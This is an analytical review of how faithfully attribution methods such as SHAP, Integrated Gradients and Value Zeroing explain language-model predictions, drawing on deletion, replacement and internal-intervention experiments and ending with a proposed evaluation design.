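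In an appendix to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) argue that Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that measure changes in probability. This need not hold when a test removes several words, as the "great" and "superb" example shows. In their deletion test, which counted how often the predicted label flipped, Value Zeroing had the highest average of the existing methods on Llama, at 0.286. Integrated Gradients scored 0.245, close to the 0.231 for randomly assigned scores.

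Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared SHAP with gradient methods on BERT. They masked the top-scoring 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and combined the falls in the model's output into one comprehensiveness score:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
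| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Shapley-Grad-Att-CLS | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, ignoring negative gradients, and sums the results for each token. SHAP beat it on all three datasets, and also on the sufficiency test. However, Eggen and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for short sentences by replacing absent tokens with the mask token, and their test removes tokens the same way. On those sentences, the exact values scored 0.215 and SHAP scored 0.216, so sampling error made almost no difference there.

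The method in the third row is a gradient method despite its name. It uses only the attention from BERT's classification token, a marker at the start of the text whose final state determines the prediction. Its value function adds up one number per word, so each word's Shapley value is that number. It needs one forward and one backward pass, yet it roughly matched SHAP on SST-2 and clearly beat it on the long IMDb reviews. SHAP's lead over Grad-SAM is therefore not evidence that removing words works better than using gradients. The study did not test Integrated Gradients.

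### Deleting words or replacing them

Removing most of a sentence may change the output just because the remaining text is strange. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) addresses this by comparing each attribution with random choices. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, measures how much of the prediction survives, and repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so an uninformative attribution would score about 50%. Because the random sets produce equally strange text, the comparison controls for much of this effect.

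They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using attention and plain gradients but not SHAP. In one version, they deleted the other 80% of tokens. In the other, they replaced those tokens with text from other examples, after filtering out words that gave away the answer. For Llama 3.2, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two versions gave these win rates:

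| Attribution | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Deleting tokens slightly favors attention, while replacing them strongly favors gradients. But switching from deletion to replacement can also raise attention's win rate. On long film reviews, it rose from 71.3% to 91.8% for the same model.

Other details of the setup mattered as much. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded the prompt for GPT-2 on the same sentence-pair task, the gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. On German text, GPT-2's gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when it kept half. The choice of k also affects how much the methods agree. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2023 study by Jonathan Kamp and colleagues that reduced disagreement by estimating k dynamically instead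 of fixing it.

Basu and Chakraborty call attributions with win rates under 50% "anti-faithful", and count 18 of these among their 56 English settings with deletion. Fourteen of the 18 involve gradients. But only two of the 18 are below 40%, and the other sixteen are close enough to 50% that the attribution may be uninformative. The evidence that plain gradients often do no better than chance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they point to the wrong words.

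Their only results for Integrated Gradients and LIME come from BERT. When the test kept only the top tokens of short film-review sentences, LIME preserved 62% of the prediction, Integrated Gradients 49% and the plain gradient 39%. For full-length reviews, the plain gradient preserved 52%, LIME 18% and Integrated Gradients 15%. The plain gradient moved from last to first on the same kind of task, so neither masking nor gradients has a general advantage here.

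Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful attributions highlight the words that people pick. On three models, the correlation between the win rate and the overlap with human choices was below 0.04 in absolute value. This undermines the case for using human intuition to choose between methods.

It also limits what we can learn from Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, which compares Integrated Gradients, a version of Kernel SHAP and attention on DistilBERT. Kancharla found Integrated Gradients the most stable and intuitive, and SHAP noisy and sensitive to its settings. But Kancharla reports no faithfulness scores, and judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction. SHAP's noise is also to be expected, because the estimator samples coalitions, and more samples might have reduced it.

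### Keeping the same share of the text

Some tests keep or remove each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. These tests use the size of the scores and not just their order, but they favor methods that assign high scores to many words. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 18 with Integrated Gradients and 8 with Value Zeroing. Random scores then beat both methods on sufficiency, because the model received more of the review.

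Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power, chosen separately for each attribution so that the expected share of words kept is the same. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 50% of them on average and the second keeps 36%. Squaring the first method's scores gives the second's, so a test that keeps 36% of the words on average treats the two methods identically.

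They applied the corrected test to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three classification tasks and two tasks with open-ended answers. The scores below combine results for shares from 5% to 95%, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Keep, Llama | Keep, Mistral | Remove, Llama | Remove, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
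| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

The gradient methods beat random scores when the test kept words. When the test removed words, Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores on Mistral and slightly worse on a 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.366 against 0.377). On the same Llama model, it did better than random scores when words were kept (0.601 against 0.510). Estimation error may explain part of the weakness, because Huang and Chan used only 16 points on the integration path, fewer than the method's inventors recommend.

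Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with a form of attention. It has the best removal scores in the table, but Huang and Chan used the same kind of score to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model. Its lead on Llama also depends on one question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with below 0.9 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing has the highest average (0.568), and Grad-ELLM averages 0.550.

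Huang and Chan also ran the test with the model's attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. On Llama, Value Zeroing then rose to first place in the removal test and Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine methods. Unless the weights are frozen, the model can redirect attention when a word is removed, so the test measures how well the remaining words can compensate as well as what the removed word contributed under the original attention weights.

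The comparison shows that gradient methods don't always beat chance on models of this size. It doesn't include SHAP, so it can't show whether SHAP is more faithful than gradient methods.

### Intervening inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP with gradient methods by changing a language model's internal state. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. This network rewrites the layer's state as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used attributions to score each feature's effect on the probe.

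For the main comparison, they selected 116 features and increased them one at a time at the last token of a review. They measured how much each increase changed GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If the attributions were faithful, features with larger scores would have larger effects, and the sign of each score would match the direction of the effect.

One of the probes was linear. There, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input are the same formula, so they agreed perfectly. With the other probe, a small neural network, the methods could differ. Spearman's ρ was 0.80 between the two gradient methods, 0.62 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.42 between SHAP and Gradient×Input. Agreement with the measured effects was much lower:

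| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the first two figures for size were statistically significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features at every token instead of only the last, the three correlations with size were 0.210, 0.152 and 0.195, and none was significant.

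SHAP and Integrated Gradients are practically tied. The three methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the model. They all explained the same probe relative to the same sample of background sentences, so any fault in that setup would affect them all. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had less in common.

The low correlations do not show that SHAP performs poorly in general. The SHAP values for the neural probe came from Deep SHAP, which is not guaranteed to give exact Shapley values for a network. They also explained the probe's output, while the experiment measured GPT-2's. The probe classified 73.5% of reviews correctly, and a feature could help it do so without affecting whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful" next, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate poorly with the experiment's results.

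Averaging may explain much of the failure to predict direction. Each feature's score was its average signed attribution over 2,000 reviews. In the linear probe, an attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in 100 background reviews. For example, a feature might have a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 in half of all reviews and 0 in the rest. If the background reviews are also evenly split, its attributions are +1 and −1, which average to zero. If 55 of the background reviews contain the feature, the average becomes −0.1, and if 45 do, it becomes +0.1. The sign then depends on which reviews are in the background sample, although increasing the feature always raises the probe's output.

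The results for the linear probe fit this explanation. The averaged attributions correlated with direction at −0.054, compared with 0.410 for the probe's weights. The same cancellation affects Deep SHAP on the neural probe, because swapping a review with a background review reverses the sign of every attribution.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that averaging SHAP scores loses information about direction. With averaged scores, SHAP's correlation with the direction in which GPT-2's output moved was −0.311 for the linear probe and −0.438 for the neural one. When they scored 100 reviews individually, set features to zero and counted only active features, the correlations rose to 0.144 and 0.094, which are still too weak to predict the direction well.

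### Planting a known cause

Another test makes a known change to the text and checks whether the attribution finds it. Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the sentiment word from sentences that had exactly one, and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences. The features whose activation changed should represent the edit, so the researchers measured how well attributions separated those features from randomly chosen others. They used AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, for which guessing gives 0.5.

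SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for added words but only 0.520, barely above chance, for deleted words. The deletions did usually affect the model, since GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of them. Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input and averaged SHAP all had the same results, 0.792 for added words and 0.509 for deleted words, so this test does not distinguish SHAP from the gradient methods.

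Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence, because a deletion may spread small changes over many features. This is plausible because, for the linear probe, a feature gets the same attribution in every sentence where it is inactive, so the score of a feature that has become inactive carries no information about the deleted word.

But the two edits also differ in position. The added word always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while the deleted word could be anywhere. To separate the two explanations, one could delete words from the end of some sentences and add words near the beginning of others.

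A stronger version of the test would plant a known cause during training, for example by adding a rare word to many of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. If adding that word to new reviews changes the predictions, the model relies on it, and researchers can check whether each attribution method ranks it first. This test doesn't obviously favor masking or gradients, but finding one strong word is easier than explaining an ordinary prediction that depends on many weak ones.

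### Sorting the disagreements

Many disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities. The effect of removing "not" from "not bad" differs from the word's Shapley value, and both numbers are correct. The same is true when two attributions use different reference texts or explain different outputs. More computation won't make such attributions agree, so a user has to decide first which quantity to measure.

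Estimation error is easier to recognise because it shrinks with more computation. It includes the random variation in sampled Shapley values, a coarse approximation of the path in Integrated Gradients, and probably much of the gap between Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients in 2022. Repeating each method shows how much of a disagreement random error could explain. If two runs of SHAP have a correlation of 0.64, and Integrated Gradients gives the same result every time, independent random errors would limit the correlation between the methods to about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Random error could then explain most of the disagreement if the observed correlation were 0.75, but not if it were 0.3. None of the comparisons above reports such a limit.

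It is still unclear which method better predicts how a language model responds to changes that neither used in its calculation. To test this, researchers could use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain the log-probability that an open model assigns to a fixed answer. They would give both methods the same words or phrases as features and the same reference text, and increase the computation until repeated runs agreed. For most language models, the reference would have to be actual text, such as a neutral rewrite with the same number of tokens, because an all-zero embedding isn't text that SHAP can use.

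The researchers would then need a separate set of edits, written by people before anyone saw the attributions. Some edits would change one word and others several, but the text would always still read naturally. The researchers would treat the attribution scores as predictions: removing a word's contribution should lower the output by that word's score, and changing several words should lower it by the sum of their scores. They would compare these predictions with the actual changes, use occlusion and random scores as baselines, and report results for short and long texts separately.

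These edits should use wording that differs from the reference text, because restoring the reference would reproduce SHAP's own coalitions and give it the advantage it has in masking tests. If the neutral reference for "strong earnings" is "stable earnings", the edits might use "weak earnings" or "earnings beyond all expectations". Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to predict the effect of such edits well. If occlusion predicted it as well as SHAP did, there would be little reason to use SHAP, which needs more computation. If Integrated Gradients did better than both, the objection that its path runs through meaningless embeddings would matter much less in practice.
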